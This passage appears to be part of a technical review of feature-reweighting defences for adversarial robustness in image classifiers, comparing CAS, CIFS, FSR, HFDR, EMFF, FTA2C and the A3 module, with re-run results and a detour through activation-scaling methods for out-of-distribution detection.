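| | AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.40% | 43.65% |

In the re-run, both methods were more robust than the plain network under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack. From PGD-20 to AutoAttack, accuracy fell by 4.8 points for the plain network, 6.6 for CAS and 7.7 for CIFS. The plain network still came last when Gonçalves and colleagues combined the weaker attacks, counting an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all of FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W. It scored 46.05%, against 46.97% for CAS and 47.55% for CIFS.

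The differences under AutoAttack are less than a point here and could be due to chance in a single training run. But Gonçalves and colleagues tested two networks on three datasets with three training methods, and both CAS and CIFS scored 0.5 to 2.1 points below the plain network under AutoAttack in all eighteen combinations. They list no separate attack on the auxiliary predictions in their evaluation settings. Adding one to AutoAttack and counting the worst result for each image could only lower the figures for CAS and CIFS.

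The earlier AutoAttack results do not seriously contradict this. Yan and colleagues used two of the four component attacks, on 2,000 test images. Their figure for the plain network is nearly the same as in the re-run, and their figure for CIFS is 2.6 points higher, so the missing attacks may account for much of the difference. Bai and colleagues report a gain for CAS that is harder to reconcile with the other two studies. The gain is 2.8 points at the end of training but 0.8 at the best epoch (47.40% against 46.58%), and they do not report adapting AutoAttack to target the auxiliary classifier.

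One reason to treat the re-run with some care is that CAS lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 82.45%, whereas it had raised it by more than two points in the two earlier studies. Gonçalves and colleagues used the official code and recommended settings for each method, but something in the training may not have suited CAS. CIFS also lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy, more than in its original evaluation. For this ResNet-18, the drop in clean accuracy is large enough to account for the drop under AutoAttack. Of the clean images each network classified correctly, the share still classified correctly under attack was 52.1% for the plain network, 52.6% for CAS and 54.1% for CIFS. For the WideResNet-34-10, however, the plain network had the highest share, at 55.0%, compared with 53.9% for CAS and 54.2% for CIFS.

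### What remains of the relevance hypothesis

The hypothesis that relevance-based reweighting makes a network robust has lost most of its support. CAS fails when the attacker targets the first guess. CIFS withstands that attack, but its gain nearly disappears at the best epoch on CIFAR-10, becomes a loss under TRADES, and is absent under the full AutoAttack. CIFS seems to reduce late overfitting, but this benefit comes from training with the module and may have little to do with how it rescales features at test time. Neither paper reports switching off the gates in a trained network, which would help separate the effect of training with the module from the effect of rescaling at test time.

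The design is also circular. Identifying which channels count against the true class requires knowing the true class, which the attacker is trying to hide. A probe that uses the same perturbed features as the rest of the network provides no independent evidence about it. Considering the top two classes softens the problem by postponing the decision, but the later layers must still make it from the same features.

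This leaves open whether the hypothesis would hold if the gates had a more reliable measure of relevance. Later researchers mostly changed other parts of the design. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) scales single activations instead of whole channels, and the paper introducing feature separation and recalibration (FSR) argues that suppressed features may still contain useful information.

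## Separating and repairing non-robust features: FSR and its successors

CAS and CIFS scale down the channels that count against the predicted class. Kim, Cho and colleagues argued in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that this discards useful information. Their module, FSR, also sorts activations into helpful and harmful ones, but it then tries to correct the harmful ones and passes both groups to the next layer. FSR has been more robust to AutoAttack than CAS and CIFS, but its gains are small and may come largely from the extra layers it adds.

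### Why correct a misleading feature?

Ilyas and colleagues found that a network can learn to classify images from non-robust features alone. From this, Kim and colleagues infer that the activations responsible for a wrong answer under attack still contain clues to the right one.

The earlier work found that non-robust features predict the label on clean images. This doesn't by itself show that FSR can recover useful information from them, because FSR reads them after an attack that may have overwritten it. But an attacker with a small budget usually changes which of two classes scores higher without removing all the evidence for the true one. In the experiments with CIFS, the true class often remained the attacked network's second guess. Some evidence therefore survives, but whether a small network can extract more of it than the ordinary layers already do has to be tested.

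### From scores to a soft mask

FSR feeds a feature map f to a "separation network" of three convolutional layers, which assigns a score r to the activation at each position in each channel. A high score means that the activation should help the classifier even under attack.

Kim and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax to turn the scores into a mask. They avoided the simplest option, a hard mask that is 1 for activations with high scores and 0 for the rest, because a hard threshold has no useful gradient. This makes the mask difficult to train and can also cause gradient masking. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) developed the Gumbel-softmax in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* for training networks that make random discrete choices.

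Suppose a network should choose "keep" with probability p and "block" with probability 1 − p. One way to make this choice is to draw two random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1, and turn each into a noise value

g = −log(−log(u))

Values produced in this way follow what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. The network then compares log(p) + g₁ with log(1 − p) + g₂ and picks the larger. This yields "keep" with probability exactly p. The randomness now enters as a separate ingredient, so p affects the comparison through an ordinary formula, but picking the larger of two numbers is still a jump. Jang and colleagues replaced the jump with a softmax, which divides both numbers by a temperature τ and returns a value between 0 and 1:

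m = e^((log p + g₁)/τ) / (e^((log p + g₁)/τ) + e^((log(1 − p) + g₂)/τ))

FSR sets p = σ(r). Since log(p) − log(1 − p) is then just r, the formula simplifies to

m = σ((r + g₁ − g₂) / τ)

so the mask is a sigmoid gate with noise added to its score. Take an activation with a score of 0.3, and suppose the draws are u₁ = 0.2 and u₂ = 0.7. The noise values are −0.48 and 1.03, and the sum in the brackets is about −1.21. At τ = 10 the mask is 0.47, at τ = 1 it is 0.23, and at τ = 0.1, the value that FSR uses, it is 0.000006. A low temperature therefore gives nearly hard decisions. Jang and colleagues note the price, which is that gradients vary more from draw to draw. They usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, whereas FSR keeps it fixed.

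At test time, Kim and colleagues remove the randomness by setting every u to its average, 0.5. Both noise values are then 0.37 and cancel, leaving

m = σ(r / 0.1) = σ(10r)

Once trained, the network contains an ordinary, rather steep sigmoid gate. The noise affects the mask only during training, but its effect there is large. With a score of 0.3, the mask is above 0.5, closer to "keep", in only 57% of training passes, but at test time it is always 0.95. To produce a consistent mask during training, the separation network must output scores far from zero, which probably also makes its decisions harder for an attacker to flip.

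A fixed mask avoids the false security of a defence that draws random numbers at test time, but gradient masking is still possible. The slope of σ(10r) is 2.5 at r = 0 but about 0.0005 at r = 1, so the gradient gives an attacker almost no information about how to flip a confident decision.

### Splitting, correcting and adding

The mask divides the feature map into a robust part and a non-robust part:

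f⁺ = m · f

f⁻ = (1 − m) · f

A "recalibration network" R, also with three convolutional layers, looks at the non-robust part and computes a correction. The mask confines this correction to the activations with low scores, and the module then adds everything up:

f̃ = f⁺ + f⁻ + (1 − m) · R(f⁻)

Because f⁺ and f⁻ sum to the original f, this is the same as

f̃ = f + (1 − m) · R(f⁻)

FSR is a residual block, like those in a ResNet, with a gate on its added branch. It can strengthen or weaken an activation by adding to it rather than multiplying it. Nothing in the output has been suppressed, although the first step looks like the suppression in CAS.

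If an attacked picture of a cat has a cat activation of 1.0 and a dog activation of 0.9, with masks of 0.95 and 0.05, discarding the non-robust part leaves 0.95 and 0.045. If R proposes corrections of 0.4 and −0.6, FSR adds 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the first activation and 0.95 × (−0.6) = −0.57 to the second, which gives 1.02 and 0.33. When the mask is right, as here, discarding gives cat the larger lead. But if an attacker reverses the mask, discarding removes nearly all the evidence for cat, while FSR still passes on the original 1.0 plus R's correction.

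The direct path from f to f̃ also affects how much one can trust the evaluation. MeanSparse completely blocks the gradient of many features. In FSR, this path has a slope of one for every feature, so a gradient attack can at least use the gradient from the original features' contribution.

### What the losses teach the mask

Without further guidance, nothing would make the scores reflect robustness. Kim and colleagues therefore attach a small auxiliary classifier, which predicts the class separately from each part. The separation loss is

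L_sep = −log p⁺(true class) − log p⁻(likeliest wrong class)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the auxiliary classifier computes from f⁺ and f⁻, and the likeliest wrong class comes from the network's final output. To reduce this loss, the mask has to put evidence for the true class into f⁺ and evidence for its closest rival into f⁻. The recalibration loss uses the same auxiliary classifier on the corrected non-robust part:

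L_rec = −log p̃⁻(true class)

By design, one loss pushes the non-robust part to look like a dog before the correction, and the other pushes it to look like a cat afterward. Training adds both losses, with equal weight, to the usual adversarial training loss.

The term "robust" overstates what the mask learns, since L_sep trains it to sort activations by the class they support on attacked training images. The mask also has the same circularity problem as CAS and CIFS, because the separation network receives only features that the attacker has already altered.

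The exact target for f⁻ doesn't matter much for robustness. In Kim and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (2023), training the auxiliary classifier to give all classes equal probability resulted in 47.90% accuracy under the worst of four attacks and 85.16% clean accuracy. Using the most likely wrong class as the target resulted in 48.34% and 81.46%, respectively. The equal-probability target looks better for most purposes.

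### The original results

The main experiments used a budget of 8/255 and three kinds of training: standard adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without and with FSR. "Worst of four" counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks: FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W.

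| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Worst of four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.02 → 81.46% | 48.22 → 52.47% | 45.51 → 48.34% | 44.11 → 46.41% |
| TRADES | 86.31 → 84.49% | 50.74 → 52.27% | 47.89 → 49.28% | 46.81 → 48.45% |
| MART | 82.73 → 83.28% | 50.88 → 54.80% | 45.98 → 48.36% | 44.27 → 46.55% |

The improvement of "up to 8.57%" quoted in the abstract comes from a single setting, a VGG16 (an older convolutional network) trained with TRADES on the house numbers of SVHN and attacked with PGD-20. The same model gained 7.81 points under PGD-100 and 4.83 under the worst of four attacks. With the same network and training method on CIFAR-10, the gain under PGD-20 was 2.56 points. A typical gain is around two points. Averaged over the three kinds of training, a ResNet-18's accuracy under the worst of the four attacks rose by 2.20 points on CIFAR-10, 2.30 on SVHN, 2.08 on Tiny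 ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and 0.67 on CIFAR-100.

According to Kim and colleagues, clean accuracy falls because clean images contain no malicious activations, so a module built to find and correct them changes harmless ones instead.

They also ran attacks that do not use the defended network's gradients. Under two transfer attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, FSR raised the accuracy of the standard adversarially trained network from 59.03% to 62.53% and from 46.56% to 50.50%. Under NAttack, which can query the network up to 40,000 times per image, accuracy rose from 39.55% to 52.65%, by far the largest gain on CIFAR-10. This gain may be unreliable, because NAttack brought the network without FSR below its AutoAttack accuracy of 44.11%, which an attack without gradients should rarely do. NAttack ran on only 1,000 images, and the paper does not state its query budget,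 so the two figures may not be comparable. FSR gained thirteen points under NAttack but only two under AutoAttack, which may also mean that it makes the network harder to search by queries.

The supplement adds the usual checks for gradient masking. Accuracy fell steadily with more PGD steps and larger perturbation budgets, reaching zero when the budget was unlimited. Neither the paper nor the supplement reports an attack designed for FSR. Such an attack could include the auxiliary classifier's predictions in its loss, as Yan and colleagues did with CAS, or compute gradients through a less steep sigmoid so that they don't vanish where mask values are close to 0 or 1.

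### Discarding against recalibrating

Kim and colleagues tested their central claim by training versions of the network without one of the two stages, and by passing only some of the features inside the full module to the final layer. These tests are close to the two controls that any gated model needs. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Version | AutoAttack accuracy |
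|---|---|
| no module | 44.11% |
| separation only: non-robust part discarded | 44.96% |
| recalibration only: whole map corrected, no mask | 45.47% |
| full module, only f⁺ passed on | 45.82% |
| full module, only the corrected f⁻ passed on | 44.52% |
| full module, only the uncorrected f⁻ passed on | 28.39% |
| full module | 46.41% |

Recalibrating non-robust features works better than discarding them, but much of the advantage seems to arise in training. A network trained with the full module still scored 45.82% when the recalibrated features were removed at test time, about 0.6 points less than with them. A network trained without recalibration scored 44.96%, another 0.9 points lower. These are single runs, and the gaps are not far above the noise that Huang and colleagues measured between repeated runs.

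The accuracy of the uncorrected f⁻ gives some support to the original argument. Although the mask has learned to collect misleading evidence in f⁻, those activations alone yield 28% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The jump to 44.52% after correction is harder to interpret. R's input includes both the non-robust activations and the pattern of which activations the mask has removed, and that pattern may carry the separation network's own information about the class. R could use this information to raise accuracy even if the misleading activations held few clues of their own.

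A version that passes on f⁺ + f⁻, which equals the original f, is missing. It would be informative because it would remove only the correction.

To test whether the mask needs to be learned, the supplement replaced it with a random one, and worst-of-four accuracy fell to 46.77%, below the 47.60% with no mask. A hard mask, which thresholds the sigmoid at 0.5, did about as badly (46.91%), and its 44.26% under AutoAttack was practically the same as with no module. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the Gumbel-softmax prevents gradient masking. Another possible explanation is that a threshold passes no gradient back to the separation network, so unless they added a substitute gradient, which they do not mention, the network could not learn from the losses and its mask would have been close to random. Jang and colleagues had described a suitable substitute in 2016, which uses the hard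 choice in the forward pass and the soft one for the gradient. That version or a plain sigmoid without noise would have made a fairer comparison.

### Two re-runs by other groups

Gonçalves and colleagues retrained FSR for their 2026 comparison, along with two later modules that this section comes to below. These are the AutoAttack accuracies with standard adversarial training:

| Dataset and network | Plain | FSR | EMFF | FTA2C |
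|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.28% | 45.92% | 45.84% | 45.42% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 48.18% | 48.80% | 49.10% | 48.10% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 21.26% | 21.94% | 24.02% | 21.82% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 23.70% | 22.28% | 26.22% | 22.07% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 16.42% | 16.60% | 17.43% | 15.30% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 18.79% | 19.28% | 19.45% | 18.93% |

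On CIFAR-10, FSR raised accuracy in all six combinations of network and training method, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points under standard training and 1.8 under MART. Over all eighteen combinations, accuracy rose in fourteen and fell in four, with an average change of +0.2 points. These results are better than those for CAS and CIFS, but the average is far below the two-point gain reported in the original paper.

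Kim and colleagues attributed the weak results on CIFAR-100 to the low resolution of its images, citing the larger gains on Tiny ImageNet. In the original experiments, the worst-of-four accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet rose by 1.7 to 2.5 points, but in the re-run it stayed level under standard training and fell by 0.7 to 0.9 points under the other two methods. Perhaps the number of classes matters more than the resolution. The separation loss assigns all misleading evidence to one wrong class, which is a cruder description when there are a hundred or two hundred classes.

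An earlier re-run contradicts the worst of these results. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, found that FSR raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 51.69% to 53.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.86% to 28.56% on CIFAR-100. Their plain networks scored about four points higher on each dataset than those of Gonçalves and colleagues. They took their baseline from work that selects the best epoch on held-out images, so the gap may be due to late overfitting in the networks of Gonçalves and colleagues. If so, FSR's benefit on CIFAR-10 does not depend on stopping training too late, whereas the benefit of CIFS largely did. On CIFAR-100, FSR can raise or lower accuracy depending on the training recipe.

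### Do the added parameters explain the gains?

FSR adds 1.26 million parameters (11%) to a ResNet-18 and 1.56 million (3%) to a WideResNet-34-10. Gonçalves and colleagues object that recalibration blocks mainly add parameters, in layers that hardly differ from the rest of the network.

Parameter count alone is a poor explanation for the gains. Peng and colleagues gained almost nothing from enlarging a WideResNet, and FTA2C, which adds 10.7 million parameters to a ResNet-18, did no better than FSR on that network under standard training. The position of the added parameters may matter more. Kim and colleagues got their best results by inserting FSR after the network's last block, where only averaging and one linear layer remain in an ordinary ResNet-18. Inserting it after the first or second block made worst-of-four accuracy slightly lower than the plain network's. In its best position, FSR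 thus adds several nonlinear layers, with their own loss, just before the features become class scores.

The ablation without a mask comes closest to testing this. It corrects the whole feature map, so it is essentially an ordinary residual block trained with the recalibration loss. It gained 1.36 points under AutoAttack, compared with 2.30 for the full module, so on present evidence more than half of FSR's gain does not require sorting features into robust and non-robust ones. The remaining 0.94 points could come from the learned mask, the separation network's additional parameters, or both. Kim and colleagues do not report results for an unmasked block as large as the whole module, which would separate these effects.

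### Recalibrating by frequency

Zhang and colleagues also separated and recalibrated features, but they divided them by frequency. An image's low frequencies are its broad shapes, and its high frequencies are fine detail and texture. Removing high frequencies from test images barely reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, which suggests that the networks had largely learned to ignore fine detail. This is a sensible defence because attacks mostly alter that detail, but it also discards useful information.

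Their module, HFDR, sits after the network's first convolutional layer. A fixed filter and a small convolution extract a fine-detail version of the feature map X, and subtraction gives a coarse version. A Gumbel-softmax with fixed noise compares the two at every position and produces a mask A, which is high where fine detail dominates. The output is

f̂ = (1 − A) · X + A · φ(A · X)

where φ is a recalibration network with three convolutional layers. FSR adds a correction to the original feature, but HFDR replaces the masked portion outright. An additional loss pushes the ratio of A to 1 − A in each channel towards a set value, so that the network cannot simply ignore the detail. The chosen value is 0.1. If A were uniform, that would assign about 9% of the weight to fine detail, and the loss also penalises a higher share, so this is a modest cure for the neglect of high frequencies.

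HFDR raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 trained with standard adversarial training from 51.69% to 53.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.86% to 30.27% on CIFAR-100. These gains were larger than FSR's in the same comparison. In a ResNet-18, the module alone raised accuracy from 47.10% to 47.83%, and the additional loss raised it to 48.33%.

The researchers also trained networks on each part of the split separately. The "high-frequency" part gave 46.27% and the "low-frequency" part 46.13%, and they took this as proof that fine detail carries meaning. But each part is the complete feature map multiplied by a mask, and the first still contains broad shapes wherever A is above zero, so the near-equal scores are weak evidence about frequency. The gain may well be real, though the 2026 re-run did not include HFDR, and Zhang and colleagues tested for gradient masking mainly with transfer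 attacks.

### EMFF and FTA2C

Evidence-based multi-feature fusion (EMFF), which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, uses features from several layers together. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, it estimates how uncertain each layer's features are and uses these estimates to refine the features. It relies on evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, making it possible to distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

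EMFF was the most consistent of the three modules in the re-run. It raised AutoAttack accuracy in seventeen of the eighteen combinations, by 1.3 points on average, with the largest gains on CIFAR-100, where FSR was weakest. One possible reason is that an attack has to mislead several layers in a coordinated way to change their combined evidence. The re-run does not test this explanation. It also gives no parameter count for EMFF, so here too the module's size might contribute to the gains.

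FTA2C (Gao et al., 2026) builds on FSR and refines the recalibration by bringing the features of an attacked image closer to those of its clean original. In the re-run this worked only with TRADES, where accuracy rose in all six cases, by 0.9 points on average. With the other two training methods, accuracy fell in seven of twelve cases. TRADES already trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images, which may make the alignment easier to learn. Even with TRADES, the gain is small for a network with nearly twice as many parameters as a plain ResNet-18.

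*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the same scheme from single images to data that describe each object in several ways. It passes the features it identifies as adversarial through a small network, which is trained so that its output predicts the true class, and adds that output to the clean features. The paper justifies this with a weaker version of FSR's argument, that some of these features are merely clean ones with poor robustness and should be easy to recover.

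## Amplifying and attenuating activations: from detecting unfamiliar inputs to the A3 module

FSR and its successors use extra layers to correct misleading features. Activation amplification and attenuation (A3), which Gonçalves and colleagues introduced in June 2026, is a much smaller module. It divides the channels of a late layer into two groups and scales each group by a factor that depends on how large the features are. A similar factor was first used in out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising images unlike the training data.

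In the 2026 re-run, A3 was more robust than the seven rival methods in most settings. However, most of its gain under AutoAttack remains with the module switched off, so the benefit seems to come mainly from training with it.

### One factor for every feature

A classifier trained on photographs of a thousand kinds of object will assign one of those thousand labels to a chest X-ray too. An out-of-distribution detector tries to flag such an image before anyone relies on the label. Many detectors use the energy score,

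energy score = log Σₖ e^(vₖ)

where vₖ is the network's score for class k. (The energy itself is the negative of this number.) If one class is far ahead, the energy score is close to that class's score. Networks tend to produce higher scores for images that resemble their training data, so the detector accepts an image as familiar if its energy score exceeds a threshold.

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a simple change to the last layer's features makes this detector much more accurate. Their method, ASH, sets most of an image's features to zero (90% of them in one of the best ImageNet versions) and multiplies the rest by

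exp(s₁ / s₂)

Here s₁ is the sum of all the features and s₂ is the sum of those that survive. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, then tested it on four collections of unfamiliar ones. A ResNet-50 wrongly accepted 58.4% of the unfamiliar images with the plain energy score, 50.3% with a version of ASH that only pruned, and 22.8% with full ASH.

Pruning may even be harmful. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, proposed SCALE, which multiplies every feature by exp(s₁/s₂) and removes none. The sum s₂ still covers only the largest features, the top 15% on ImageNet. These features hold a smaller share of the total on familiar images, so s₁/s₂ and the scaling factor are larger. For the same reason, pruning removes more from familiar images, which moves their energy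 scores closer to those of unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a familiar image has the feature values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and s₂ is the sum of the top two. Then s₁, the sum of all four, is 10, s₂ is 7, and the scaling factor is exp(10/7) = 4.17. An unfamiliar image with the values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 also has a total of 10, but its top two add up to 9, so its factor is exp(10/9) = 3.04. If a two-class network gives both images the class scores 2 and 1, both have an energy score of 2.31 and no threshold can separate them. After scaling, the energy scores are 8.36 for the familiar image and 6.12 for the unfamiliar one.

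If the last layer adds no bias (a constant for each class), both images keep their labels, because multiplying all the features by the same positive number does not change the order of the class scores. With a bias, the label can change. Suppose the features contribute 1.0 and 0.8 to two classes, whose biases are 0 and 0.3. The second class has the higher score, 1.1 to 1.0, but doubling the features puts the first ahead, 2.0 to 1.9. Xu and colleagues state that SCALE cannot affect accuracy, although their formula includes a bias. The bias made no visible difference in their ImageNet experiment, where accuracy was 76.18% both with and without SCALE, compared with 75.51% for ASH.

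A common factor can therefore help decide whether to trust an answer, but it cannot correct a wrong one. To restore the right class, a defence has to treat some features differently from others.

### A threshold for each image

SCALE uses the same percentile for every image to decide which features count towards s₂. Regmi (2025), in *AdaSCALE*, made it depend on how stable the image's strongest features are. The method slightly changes the 5% of pixel values that have the least influence on the prediction, then measures how far the strongest 1% of features move:

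Q = Σⱼ |aⱼ(changed image) − aⱼ(original image)|

These features moved more on unfamiliar images. Because Q varies a lot from image to image, Regmi combined it with a second sum C, the total size of the strongest 5% of features after the change, which tends to be higher for familiar images:

Q′ = 10 · Q + C

AdaSCALE then finds the share F of familiar reference images whose Q′ is no higher than this image's, and sets the percentile to

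p = p_min + (1 − F) · (p_max − p_min)

A stable image gets a high percentile, so fewer features count towards s₂ and the factor grows. Ten reference images were enough to estimate F.

Averaged over eight ImageNet networks, AdaSCALE wrongly accepted 61.2% of unfamiliar images that closely resembled the training data, compared with 71.9% for OptFS, the previous method that worked best across architectures. The 14.94% improvement given in the abstract is this difference of about 11 percentage points, expressed in relative terms. For less similar images, the rates were 30.1% and 38.3%. AdaSCALE took 2.9 times as long as SCALE. Changing random pixels reduced this to 1.6 times and worked about as well. A newer detector, *Catalyst* (2026), had a reported error of 39.5% on CIFAR-100, against 58.4%, when combined with a method that clips unusually large features.

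AdaSCALE perturbs an image to test its stability, not to cause an error. Regmi also ran the detector on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, without attacking the test images. It again did better than SCALE (60.2% against 67.0% on the harder images; lower is better).

Such detectors struggle with adversarial attacks. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested sixteen detectors, including ASH and SCALE, on adversarial examples. They judged two partially robust, but not ASH or SCALE. An attacked picture of a cat still shows a cat, so its features may not look unfamiliar. That scaling helps detect unfamiliar inputs is therefore little reason to expect it to protect a classifier from attacks.

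### How A3 scales two groups of channels

A3 first computes a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each channel. It uses the Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.1, as FSR does, so most values end up close to 0 or 1. The module then adds up the magnitudes of all the channels (s₁) and of the masked channels (s₂), and computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

The masked channels receive f and the others receive 1 − f:

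Scale(z, m) = m · f + (1 − m) · (1 − f)

From this, A3 can produce two versions of the features:

z_att = z · (1 − Scale) (attenuation)

z_amp = z · (1 + Scale) (amplification)

The network uses attenuation at test time. It computes the amplified version of the features only during training, as an example of what they should not look like.

If the magnitudes are again 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the mask covers the first two channels, then s₁ = 10, s₂ = 7, and f = ln 8 / ln 11 ≈ 0.867. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by 0.133 and the others by 0.867. Amplification multiplies the masked channels by 1.867 and the others by 1.133.

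| Channel | Original | Attenuated | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (masked) | 4 | 0.53 | 7.47 |
| 2 (masked) | 3 | 0.40 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.73 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.13 |

The first channel is originally twice as large as the third, but after attenuation the third is more than three times as large as the first. A3 can therefore change the predicted class, whereas SCALE can do so only through the bias. Attenuation also reduces the sum of the features, here from 10 to 3.5.

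Attenuation sometimes shrinks the masked channels less than the others. If the mask covers only the fourth channel, s₂ is 1 and f is ln 2 / ln 11 = 0.289. Attenuation then multiplies the masked channel by 0.711 and the other three by 0.289. In this example, the masked channels shrink less than the others when they hold less than about 23% of the total magnitude.

The logarithm also makes f depend on the overall size of the features. If the magnitudes were ten times as large, the first mask would give f = ln 71 / ln 101 = 0.924 instead of 0.867. A plain ratio s₂/s₁ would be 0.7 in both cases.

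The mask is the only trainable part of this calculation. A3 adds 0.27 million parameters to a ResNet-18, about a fifth as many as FSR, so its results are unlikely to be due to network size.

### Training against a deliberately worse version

Two additional losses use the amplified features. The ranking loss penalises the network when the attenuated version's classification error is not lower than the amplified version's. It is a hinge loss, so it drops to zero once the attenuated version has the lower error, and the network cannot keep reducing it by making the amplified version worse. The contrastive loss pushes the attenuated version's class scores away from the amplified version's.

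Both versions share one mask, so training it to damage the prediction in one direction should also teach it which channels to turn down in the other. Gonçalves and colleagues tested this by changing the losses for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Losses | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ranking and contrastive | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| without the contrastive loss | 58.02% | 46.70% |
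| without the ranking loss | 51.41% | 45.41% |
| ranking replaced by the difference of the two errors, no hinge | 52.05% | 46.84% |
| ranking replaced by the attenuated version's error alone | 53.50% | 46.73% |

When the researchers replaced the ranking loss with a term that only made the amplified version worse, the network failed to learn and classified 11.2% of clean images correctly, about as many as guessing would.

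The last row of the table is the most informative because it shows the result of removing the comparison with the amplified version while keeping an ordinary error term. The comparison added 5.2 points under PGD-20 but less than 0.6 under AutoAttack.

The choice of formula for f had a similar effect. With the plain ratio s₂/s₁, accuracy was 51.95% under PGD-20 and 46.85% under AutoAttack, so the logarithm added 6.7 points under PGD-20 and 0.4 under AutoAttack. Giving 1 − f to the masked channels and f to the others made little difference under either attack (58.16% and 46.88%), presumably because training can adapt the mask to either arrangement.

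### Results of the 2026 re-run

Gonçalves and colleagues compared A3 with seven earlier methods, using the official code for each and a perturbation budget of 8/255 throughout. They tested the same eighteen combinations of network, dataset and training method as in the results for CAS and CIFS. The seven methods were CAS, CIFS, FSR, EMFF and FTA2C, along with FPCM, which addresses a network's bias towards certain frequencies, and RiFT, which fine-tunes an adversarially trained network. They did not include *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling*, an earlier attempt to scale single activations.

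The table lists the AutoAttack accuracy without and with A3.

| Dataset and network | Standard | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.28 → 47.28% | 46.98 → 49.27% | 45.88 → 47.29% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 48.18 → 51.62% | 49.33 → 51.41% | 48.51 → 50.59% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 21.26 → 24.36% | 23.05 → 24.81% | 22.19 → 24.24% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 23.70 → 27.68% | 25.51 → 26.46% | 23.96 → 28.22% |
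| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 16.42 → 18.25% | 14.80 → 17.73% | 16.92 → 18.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 18.79 → 20.43% | 18.20 → 19.07% | 19.31 → 20.69% |

A3 improved all eighteen networks by an average of 2.3 points, about a point more than EMFF did. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy changed by less than a point in every case.

A3 had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in sixteen of the eighteen combinations. Both exceptions involve the WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet. With TRADES, EMFF reached 19.99% and FPCM 19.75%, against 19.07% for A3. With MART, EMFF reached 21.35% and A3 20.69%. Some of A3's leads are narrow. For example, on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and MART, A3 reached 24.24% and EMFF 24.14%.

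The published tables appear to contain at least one copying error. For the WideResNet trained with MART, all seven of RiFT's CIFAR-10 figures are identical to those for TRADES, and all seven of its CIFAR-100 figures are identical to those for standard training. This doesn't affect A3's own results, but it makes the comparison with RiFT under MART unreliable.

A bigger reservation is that the plain networks were less robust than those in Zhang, Weng and colleagues' study of low-frequency bias. With standard adversarial training, A3 only brought the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the WideResNet on both CIFAR datasets to within 0.2 points of that study's plain networks under AutoAttack. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the close match may be a coincidence. But it is also consistent with A3 mainly preventing late overfitting, as CIFS seems to do. If so, stopping training earlier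 might achieve the same without a module. Comparing the plain and A3 networks at their best epochs would show which explanation is right.

### Switching the module off

Gonçalves and colleagues also report the comparison missing for CAS and CIFS. They trained a ResNet-18 with A3 on CIFAR-10, then changed what the module did at test time.

| Version | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
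| plain network, trained without A3 | 85.04% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| A3 switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| attenuation (the normal setting) | 84.37% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |
| amplification | 84.16% | 50.38% | 47.81% | 50.69% | 45.92% |
| masked channels removed | 85.04% | 51.02% | 48.27% | 51.22% | 46.55% |
| only masked channels kept | 32.40% | 19.65% | 19.26% | 16.34% | 15.13% |

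Under AutoAttack, A3 gained 3.00 points over the plain network. Of these, 2.44 remained with the module off, so the rescaling itself added 0.56. Under PGD-20, most of the gain came from rescaling, which added 7.10 points, while training added 2.44. All versions except the plain network share the same weights, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain the effect of turning the module on or off.

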